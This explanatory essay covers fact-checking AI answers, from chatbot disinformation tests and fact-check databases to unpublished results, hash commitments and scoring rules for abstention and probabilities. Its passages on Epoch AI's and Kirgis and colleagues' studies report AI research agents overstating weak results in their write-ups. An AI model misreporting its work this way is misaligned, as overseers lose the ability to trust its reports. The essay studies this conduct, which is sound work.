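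To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A search failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

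The chatbots' better result is impressive because the standard for search engines was generous: one good link anywhere on the first page was enough, even though a user might never open it. However, the four search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the average failure rate. NPR left Yandex out of the analysis of summaries because it rarely produced them, so the comparison between summaries and search results doesn't cover the same set of search engines.

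Google disagreed with the method. Its spokesperson said that many "so-called 'failed' responses" gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection somewhat weakens the three-quarters figure, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures. But a useful caveat can come too late in an answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The chatbot didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

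The second objection is right about how often people ask such questions, so the test can't show what share of all chatbot answers contain propaganda. But it does show how chatbots respond when someone has seen a false story and wants to check it, which is when a wrong answer is most likely to do harm.

The later test used different chatbots and stories and no malign prompts, so the rise from 48% of answers debunked in March 2025 to about 75% does not measure progress. NewsGuard had also investigated all 15 stories before the test, and some were several months old. The questions were therefore not asked in the first hours of a story, when coverage is usually scarcest.

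News coverage can also be missing in particular languages. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and that other researchers found them especially likely to cite Pravda in smaller languages such as Finnish and Danish. NPR's questions were all in English. One asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, and ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik and said that over a third of Taiwan's people had signed. But Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have plenty of news coverage.

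### After the fact-check appears

Publishing a reliable fact-check should fill a gap in coverage, at least for chatbots that find it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing this since February 2026. Just before publishing an article, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again once the article was online.

In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before an article appeared and six afterwards. Full Fact doesn't give an error rate, so these cases show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are. Most of the errors concerned pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of the window through which a passenger had nearly been sucked out of a Ryanair flight.

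After the article on the Ryanair picture appeared, every model that had been wrong gave the right answer. Grok also corrected its answer about a fake image of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model corrected its answer about an invented confrontation in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles. But two older Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and Grok still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

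Grok made a new mistake after Full Fact corrected an earlier one. It had correctly said that Britain had not banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but attributed an invented quotation to him. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. The new error looks like it came from outdated training data.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the models through the API instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, which matters when a model has to judge a picture. Google said its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already available, so the retest can't show what the website would have answered earlier.

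*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 answers from four models about 63 fabricated stories. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, and 76% of the others. Overall, 3% of answers repeated the fabrication outright, and another 16% left it unclear whether the story was true.

The 17-point gap may exaggerate the effect of fact-checks, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which probably attract other reliable coverage too. In the researchers' exploratory analysis, the models used the vocabulary of published corrections, which suggests that the checks worked through training data. If so, people asking about this week's news miss part of the benefit, which arrives only with the next model.

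### PolitiFact's answers in a database

A developer can supply fact-checks to a model directly instead of relying on a search engine to find the right one. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked and asked for PolitiFact's rating of each, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

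They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each of the six ratings equal weight. For one rating, let *P* be the share of the model's uses of it that were correct, and *R* the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is the average over the six ratings. A perfect score is 1.

Standard models answering from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built for longer reasoning scored just 0.06 higher on average, presumably because reasoning can't supply missing facts. GPT-4o's search version scored 0.50 higher than its ordinary version, but Gemini's scores fell with search on, and its answers hardly ever included a link. Supplying the most relevant summaries from the database raised scores by an average of 233%. GPT-4o did best, with a score of 0.90. Stanford's summary of the study compares this with 0.27 without the database.

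For the best system, curated evidence beat search by less than that average suggests. GPT-4o must have scored about 0.77 with search, so the database was better by about 0.13. The database also had a large advantage because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time, so a model could often score well by copying the rating. The experiment shows that models will use a good fact-check when they have one, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that they could have reached the verdict from the underlying evidence.

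DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, where performance may be worse. In the first hours of an event, the database has no article about the claim, so a search for the closest summaries will return checks of similar older claims. NewsGuard sells a service meant to shorten the delay by continually sending models new debunks, but somebody still has to investigate each claim first. Until then, the best answer may be "Not Enough Information". The PolitiFact test also allowed that answer, but it could never match the answer key because PolitiFact had rated every claim.

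## Claims about unpublished material

Fact-checkers can debunk a false news story once the evidence is public, but evidence about a private document, such as the tool descriptions that Willison asked Claude to copy, may never become public.

An empty search is weak evidence against such a claim. The formula for silence in the section on denials applies if *r* is the chance that a true claim would have left a public record. Suppose a checker thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it concerns a merger that regulators would have had to announce, *r* might be 90%, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If it concerns an internal memo, *r* might be 2%, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 49.5%. It is more useful to search for public consequences. For example, if a secret report supposedly led a city to close a bridge, a checker can look for evidence of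 the closure, which would be public.

A checker's other options depend on where the material came from. The user may have given the model a document, the model may have produced a result itself, or the model may only have mentioned a document that nobody else has seen.

### A document in the prompt

When a user supplies a document, the checker can read it too. The checker then needs to verify both that the model's answer is faithful to the text and that the text is true.

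Suppose a city engineer's memo reads "Repairs will probably cost $4 million if work starts by June." A summary that puts the cost at $4 million is unfaithful because it drops the doubt and the condition. A summary that keeps them is faithful, even if the engineer miscalculated and the repairs will cost $9 million. If the memo gives the wrong year for an election and the model corrects it without saying so, the answer is true but unfaithful, because it misleads the reader about what the memo contains. The model should give the memo's year and add that it looks like a mistake.

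*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for faithfulness called "attributable to identified sources". Roughly, a statement meets the standard if someone who has read the source would agree that, "according to this source", the statement is true. Human annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in context, since nobody can check "She rejected it" without knowing who rejected what. They then compare the statement with the source. Rashkin and colleagues tried the standard on two sets of conversational answers, a set of summaries and a set of descriptions written from tables.

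The standard doesn't cover whether a claim is true, so a checker can apply it to a confidential memo without outside evidence. Finding out whether the repairs will cost $4 million does require outside evidence, such as the contractors' quotes.

Checking sentence by sentence is slow. For *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members independently reviewed an agent's files on ten researchers, which contained 507 findings. They opened the source of each finding before recording a decision, and marked wrong values differently from overstated ones. The median file had about 45 findings. If an agent gets 98% of its findings right and its errors are independent, a file with 45 findings has a 40% chance of containing no errors.

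The method also misses omissions. The memo can support every sentence of a summary even if the summary omits the last paragraph, where the engineer withdraws the estimate. A checker therefore also has to go through the source and check what the summary leaves out.

### A document only the model has mentioned

When a chatbot cites an "internal review" that the user never supplied, the first question is whether it could have read one. It might have seen such a review in its training data or standing instructions, or by opening a page or file. The surrounding software usually records what the model opened, so a checker can find out whether it opened such a review. If the review was never public and no record shows the model opening it, confabulation is the most likely explanation.

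Willison's list is a better case than most because Claude had the tool descriptions in its context. A checker could repeat the request in several new conversations. If the wording matched each time, it would be more likely that Claude had copied the descriptions, since invented text tends to vary. But Claude might leave out the same paragraph every time, so matching answers wouldn't prove the list complete.

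An overseer shouldn't count an unpublished document as evidence until somebody produces it. But the overseer also shouldn't claim that the document doesn't exist, because the lack of a public record doesn't show that.

### Results that anyone can check

A model's own result is also unpublished when it first appears, but some results contain everything needed to check them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and announced it on 20 July 2026. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the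 determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the entire map.

The counterexample turns three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three others. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, they are

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*),
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false. Anyone can check these three outputs by hand. At the second point, for example, *u* is −1/2 and the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes longer by hand, but algebra software computes it immediately.

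*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes that for a map of this degree, roughly 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, but there are at most 360 coefficients to adjust (120 in each of the three polynomials). A random search would almost certainly have failed.

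Checkers could verify the map without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the model. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did so with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and asked for a source. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes a similar denial from an AI system. Cook's question did not include the map, so Claude could not test it. A model that has the map's formula can do the algebra without a source or a search, whatever its knowledge cutoff.

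Outsiders had to take an earlier announcement about the same conjecture on trust, because they had no short calculation with which to check it. In November 2004 the mathematician Mel Hochster emailed colleagues that the two-dimensional case was solved. Agol (2004) forwarded the email to an online group in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* records that Hochster vouched for the proof before its author had presented it in talks. His expertise made the claim more likely to be true, but the proof turned out to be flawed, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

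The quick check in 2026 covers only the mathematics. Claims about how much of the work Fable did, and with what help, still depend on what the people involved say.

### Results that rest on a write-up

Most research results can't be checked by hand. If an agent reports that it trained a model 20 times and accuracy rose by 3%, a reader has only the report as evidence. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a test for research agents, warns that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran the experiments as described.

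*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, concludes "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Human researchers had recently developed a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had not seen this method to invent one as good. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups made their results sound better than they were.

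Epoch AI could measure the shortfall because it had a human result to compare with. Such a comparison becomes less useful once models know how people got the result. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show they could have invented it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. It could search the web, but because the papers were unpublished, it could not find the answers there. The two papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

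They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering unaided, but tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and then presented weak negative results as substantive findings. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents just added caveats and continued. A cautious tone in an agent's paper therefore does not guarantee that the experiment was sound.

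The graders had spent months on the same questions, which made them unusually hard to fool. But they also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for any such bias to matter, and a repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Outsiders can judge only one of the two cases, because the researchers withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the other, where the human paper was still unpublished.

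Ordinary peer review would be a weaker check. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

Graders can also require the data behind a write-up. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which tests agents on physics problems, lets graders plot or fit an agent's data themselves to check whether a result is there, but they may not credit the agent for evidence it didn't present or inferences it didn't explain. This keeps a sympathetic expert from completing the agent's argument, which is easy to do without noticing.

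### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a known type of enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA, with a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

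Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim within days. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Mestre as saying "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago" and reports his worry that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models.

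Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre later told CNN the two findings were essentially the same. But he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and accepted that he couldn't demonstrate it. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than Anthropic's account implied.

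Mestre and Anthropic may both be right, because a system can be new to the published literature and already familiar to a team in Copenhagen. A literature search can test Anthropic's statement but not Mestre's, and it can't support the stronger suggestion that Claude was the first to notice the repeats. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", but it is unclear whether he meant the repeats or only the enzyme, which Anthropic agrees that earlier studies had identified.

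Whether Claude learned of the repeats from Mestre's team is a separate question. The matching findings are poor evidence that it did, because two groups that examine the same DNA should see the same repeats if they are there. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence, as with the copied data in the section on independent sources. If the Copenhagen drafts contained an odd error and Anthropic's report repeated it, coincidence would be hard to believe.

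Anthropic's own documents lend some support to Mestre's doubts about human direction. In the announcement, Anthropic says its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The search itself may still have been as autonomous as Anthropic claims, but the announcement's description doesn't fit the whole project.

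### Logs and reruns

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers session transcripts as evidence that Claude found the reverse transcriptase system by reading its DNA and noticing the unusual repeats. A complete, unaltered transcript proves what a model did in a session, including which files it opened and which programs it ran, so it can reveal that a claimed experiment never took place.

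A transcript doesn't record what the model had learned beforehand, so it can't settle Mestre's question about training. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude can evidently detect such patterns, which makes an independent discovery more plausible but doesn't rule out prior knowledge. All six authors work for Anthropic, so outsiders have to rely on the company's assurance that the transcripts are complete.

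Rerunning an experiment shows whether the same code and data give the same numbers. If the dataset was badly chosen, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the rerun will reproduce a worthless result. Running the enzyme search again would show whether Claude finds the repeats reliably or found them once by luck. The new search would have to use the original model, because a later model's training data might describe the discovery.

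### Inspection by an outsider

Someone outside the organization can sometimes examine material that the public can't. Anthropic has reported that Claude designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the company said that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, had independently made and tested the designs. Because the firms tested the molecules themselves, their results are good evidence about whether the proteins work, but not about how much help Claude had with the designs.

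In the enzyme dispute, an inspector trusted by both parties could read the Copenhagen drafts, check their dates and search Anthropic's training data for the team's conversations, then publish only the conclusions. Reading the drafts could settle whether Mestre's team had described the same repeats. Finding no conversations in the training data would be convincing only if the inspector had searched all of it. The public would also have to take the inspector's word.

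### A hash published in advance

A document's owner can use a hash, a fixed-length string like the one in OpenAI's MD5 example, to prove when the document existed without showing it to anyone. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm turns any text into a hash of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so even a change in capitalization is obvious.

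The owner computes the document's hash and posts it somewhere with a date that is hard to forge, such as a newspaper's classified page. The document stays private until the owner releases it, when anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the posted one. A match proves that the text existed by that date and has not changed since.

MD5 is no longer safe for this, because people can construct two different documents with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest owner could publish that hash and later reveal whichever document was more convenient. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. Short texts need extra protection, because a rival who suspects that the hidden text is one of 1,000 gene names can hash all 1,000 and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and releasing the string with the text.

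A matching hash doesn't show whether the document is true, who wrote it, or whether somebody else had the same idea earlier. It also doesn't show that the owner committed to only one version. A forecaster could post the hashes of ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To guard against this, the forecaster would have to number the hashes publicly and promise to reveal every text.

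If Mestre's team had posted the hash of a draft in 2025, it could now release the draft and prove that its description of the repeats came before Anthropic's announcement. That still wouldn't show that Claude had learned anything from the draft. Posting the hash today would prove only that the draft exists today. Anthropic could also have posted a hash of its agents' transcripts when the search ended. That would have ruled out later editing but not earlier editing, so it is safest to have software hash each entry and send the hash to an outsider while the agent is still working.

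## Provisional verdicts and scoring once the facts are known

A hash can prove what a system predicted and when, but someone still has to judge whether the prediction was good. When an event is unsettled, an overseer may have to approve an answer within minutes and wait days to learn whether it was right. Until then, the overseer can give only a *provisional verdict*, a revisable judgement of a claim based on the evidence available at a stated time.

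### Justified, true and corrected

An overseer can ask whether the evidence available at the time justified such a claim, whether the claim proved true, and, if it proved false, whether the system corrected it promptly. The table applies these questions to cases from earlier sections, including one in which a ministry announced a general's resignation on Monday and retracted the announcement on Tuesday.

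| Claim | Justified when made | Proved true | Corrected promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reports the resignation on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot reports the resignation on Monday and repeats it on Thursday | On Monday only | No | No |
| A chatbot guesses from footage alone that US forces are bombing Venezuela | No | Yes | Nothing to correct |
| NPR reports that Gabrielle Giffords has died | No | No | Within minutes, though NPR first dismissed a call from outside the operating room |

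A grader who looks only at truth rewards the guess about Venezuela and penalizes Monday's report, so a model trained on those scores learns to guess. But the grader can't ignore truth either, because outcomes show how well the grader judges support. If half the claims a grader calls well supported turn out false, the grader's standard for good support is wrong. A few hundred claims can show this, but one can't, since its outcome may be luck.

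The overseer needs the evidence as it stood when a claim was made in order to judge afterwards whether the claim was justified. Web pages change, and people who know how a story ended tend to think the outcome was obvious all along. A system should therefore save a copy of every page it relied on, with the time of retrieval.

### Four labels and a date limit

Researchers who build fact-checking systems usually record a verdict as a label. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated, and had annotators give each claim one of four labels:

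- *Supported*: the evidence backs the claim.
- *Refuted*: the evidence contradicts it.
- *Not enough evidence*: the evidence leaves at least part of the claim open.
- *Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*: sources disagree, or the claim is technically true but misleading. "Alice has never lost an election" belongs here if Alice has only ever run unopposed.

The last label covers two situations that an overseer of breaking news should distinguish. Two outlets can report different death tolls even when nobody has misled anyone.

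Annotators could use only web pages published before the date of the claim, because some earlier datasets contained evidence published days or weeks after it. A new annotator, who had not seen the fact-checkers' article, then gave a verdict from the collected evidence alone. If the two verdicts differed, fresh annotators repeated the work, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again. The final label therefore reflects what the evidence available at the time justified more than what eventually proved true.

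The date limit is only approximate. Annotators who couldn't find a claim's date used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later, and Google sometimes misdates pages. In one part of the dataset, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organization had already checked the same claim. The limit would also be too strict for breaking news, since the first report of an explosion has no earlier coverage to check it against. An overseer should use everything published up to the time of the verdict and record that time.

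People disagree about labels even when they have detailed instructions. A second group of annotators collected evidence for 100 of the claims and labelled them again. The agreement score corresponded to matching verdicts on about 71 of them.

If the evidence supports one part of a claim and leaves another open, Schlichtkrull and colleagues label the whole claim "not enough evidence". They would give that label to "US forces captured Maduro and killed 23 Venezuelan officers" because the death toll is disputed, although the capture is certain. Separate verdicts on the capture and the death toll would serve a user better.

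### When silence counts

Many fact-checking organizations rate a claim false when they find nothing to support it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough evidence" in such cases, but allowed "refuted" where a true claim would almost certainly have left a trace. Their examples show how they drew the line:

- Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier curfew, but records of one might never have reached the internet. The label is "not enough evidence".
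- India's government has announced that it will shut down the internet. The annotator found no such announcement, but the usual channels don't publish in English, so a search in English could easily miss it. The label is again "not enough evidence".
- Shakira is Canadian. Writers have covered the singer's life in great detail and none mentions a link to Canada. The label is "refuted".

These judgements follow the formula in the section on denials, where finding no record counts against a claim only to the extent that a record would be likely if the claim were true. In the first hours of an event, even a true claim is unlikely to have left a record, so finding none almost never justifies a verdict of "refuted".

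Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used a stricter rule in *LLMpedia*. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used GPT-4.1 nano to judge claims from samples of those articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. The judge could answer "refuted" only if the evidence contradicted the claim. For example, if an article says a school opened in 1920 and the source gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the source mentions only that the school is in Paris, the verdict is "insufficient".

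For GPT-5 mini's articles on a random sample of subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. Counting claims with insufficient evidence as false would have raised the share of false claims from about 1% to about 32%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is a lack of evidence rather than falsehood. That is too generous, because Wikipedia won't mention an invented detail about an obscure person, so some of the 30.5% must be false. They do accept that a claim nobody can verify today may become checkable later.

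The judge still confused silence with contradiction at times. Software changed 2.3% of its "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because its own explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". When a person reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, agreement was lowest for "refuted", at 82%, against 94% for "insufficient". (The true figure may be lower still. The person put only 24 claims in the "refuted" class, fewer than the 27 that 82% agreement requires.)

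### Asking first whether the evidence is enough

A system can make this check a separate step. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, describe EASE, which classifies news stories as real or fake. It works in three stages:

1. It searches the web, and a model trained for the purpose decides whether the results are reliable and sufficient. If they are, EASE classifies the story from them.
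2. If they aren't, EASE tries general knowledge, and another trained model decides whether that reasoning is sound. This caught a story that called Venezuela's capital "Alaskan".
3. If neither is good enough, EASE judges the story by its emotional tone.

Wei and colleagues tested EASE on 3,487 news items from June 2024 to September 2025. The real items came from outlets such as the BBC and NBC, and a language model made the fakes by changing names, places, dates, facts or style. EASE classified 75.6% of the items correctly, compared with 69.8% for the best rival, a fact-checking system called DEFAME. EASE's accuracy fell to 66.9% without training for the models that assess the evidence and the reasoning.

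The comparison is unfair to the rivals, though. Three of them answered "not enough information" for 33% to 50% of the stories, and the scoring counted each of those answers as "fake". A system that correctly answered that it lacked evidence about a real story was therefore marked wrong. EASE was never penalized this way because it always has to choose "real" or "fake".

EASE's last stage, which judges a story by its tone, is a poor substitute for abstaining. Tone alone gave the right answer for 53.5% of the stories, while calling every story real would have scored 56.3%. Adding tone to the other two stages raised accuracy from 65.9% to 75.6%, but that may be because the model that wrote the fakes had changed their style, which real hoaxers needn't do. In one example, EASE found reports of a blackout in Barcelona in April 2025 but none of a recent one. It classified a frightened post about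 a blackout as fake, partly because of the word "terrifying". The verdict was right, but someone in a real blackout might well write the same post.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, made a similar scoring choice. Shah damaged the evidence about claims that fact-checkers had refuted, then asked two small models for a verdict. The models could answer "not enough evidence", but only "refuted" counted as correct. Deleting some of the most relevant sentences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's English score from 80% to 56%. Some of that drop may reflect good judgement, because a model should stop answering "refuted" when the decisive sentence is missing. Altering those sentences lowered the score to between 17% and 22%, which is more worrying because the evidence still looked complete.

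A system gains little by abstaining on AVeriTeC, because only about 7% of the claims in the development set are labeled "not enough evidence", while 61% are labeled "refuted". Always answering "refuted" would score 61%. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o scored 53.2% on that set without evidence, and InFact, a system that gave GPT-4o a store of web articles, scored 72.4%. The proportions would be very different on the morning of a major event, so a high score on AVeriTeC doesn't show that a system will wait when evidence is lacking.

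### When to answer

Suppose a system gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. How much should it lose for a wrong answer? Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). If the system's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

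This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. The system should therefore answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A system that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% the choice makes no difference. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

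Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of zero. A wrong answer carries no penalty, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

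Suppose two chatbots each face 100 questions about this morning's news. The first answers them all and gets 40 right, while the second answers 40, gets 36 right and abstains on the rest. The first has higher accuracy, 40% to 36%, although it gave 60 wrong answers and the second gave four. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so the first scores 40 − 180 = −140 and the second scores 36 − 12 = 24.

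The threshold should depend on the harm a wrong answer would do. An overseer might require a confidence of 0.6 for a football score, which sets the penalty at 1.5, and 0.95 for a report of a death, which sets it at 19. Kalai and colleagues think matching the penalty to real harm is impractical for a general test, because the harm varies with the user and the use. They would instead state the threshold in the question, so that the system can use it when deciding whether to answer. A newsroom or a company with one kind of user can match the penalty more closely to the harm.

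Provisional verdicts work only if the system's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and its wording is a poor guide to that. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. Even so, hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

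### Scoring a probability

A system can give a probability instead of a hedge, and an overseer can score it once the facts are known. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A claim given a 70% probability scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it proves true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it proves false.

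Could a system improve its score by exaggerating? Suppose it believes the claim has a 70% chance of being true and reports a probability *q*. Its expected score is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)².

The last term is zero only when *q* is 0.7. Reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, the same system's expected score would be 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

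NPR announced Giffords's death as a certainty, which amounts to a probability of 100%. Because she survived, that earns the worst possible Brier score, 1. The 14% chance of her death after the friend's call, from the rough calculation in the section on independent confirmation, would have scored 0.02.

Repeated scoring can also measure how promptly a system corrects itself. Suppose a false rumor circulates for ten hours and a hospital denies it after one hour. A system that lowers its probability for the rumor from 70% to 5% at the denial has an average squared error of about 0.05 over the ten hours, while one that stays at 70% averages 0.49. A fair comparison measures correction time from the denial, since neither system had a reason to change its estimate before then.

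*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both predict "yes" but express very different confidence. It also warns that a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much a model learned from each question. If 90% of startling rumors are false, a system that gives every rumor a 10% chance of being true will average a Brier score of 0.09 without reading any of them. That system would also be well *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the claims it puts at 10% prove true. An overseer should therefore compare each system with one that reports only the base rate.

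### How good the forecasts are

The best evidence on calibration comes from forecasting tests, which have scored many probabilities over time. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports earlier results from ForecastBench, a test that regularly adds new questions about future events. In 2024, the best language model scored 0.136 without seeing other people's forecasts. Members of the public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional track records, scored about 0.10.

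*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports newer results on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Half came from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and half were about data series, such as whether a share price would rise. Murphy converts the Brier score to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Murphy's own system, BLF, answered the questions retrospectively with later information filtered out, while the scores for the other three systems come from forecasts submitted to ForecastBench's leaderboard. The baseline uses the crowd's forecast for market questions and past frequencies for the rest, without a language model.

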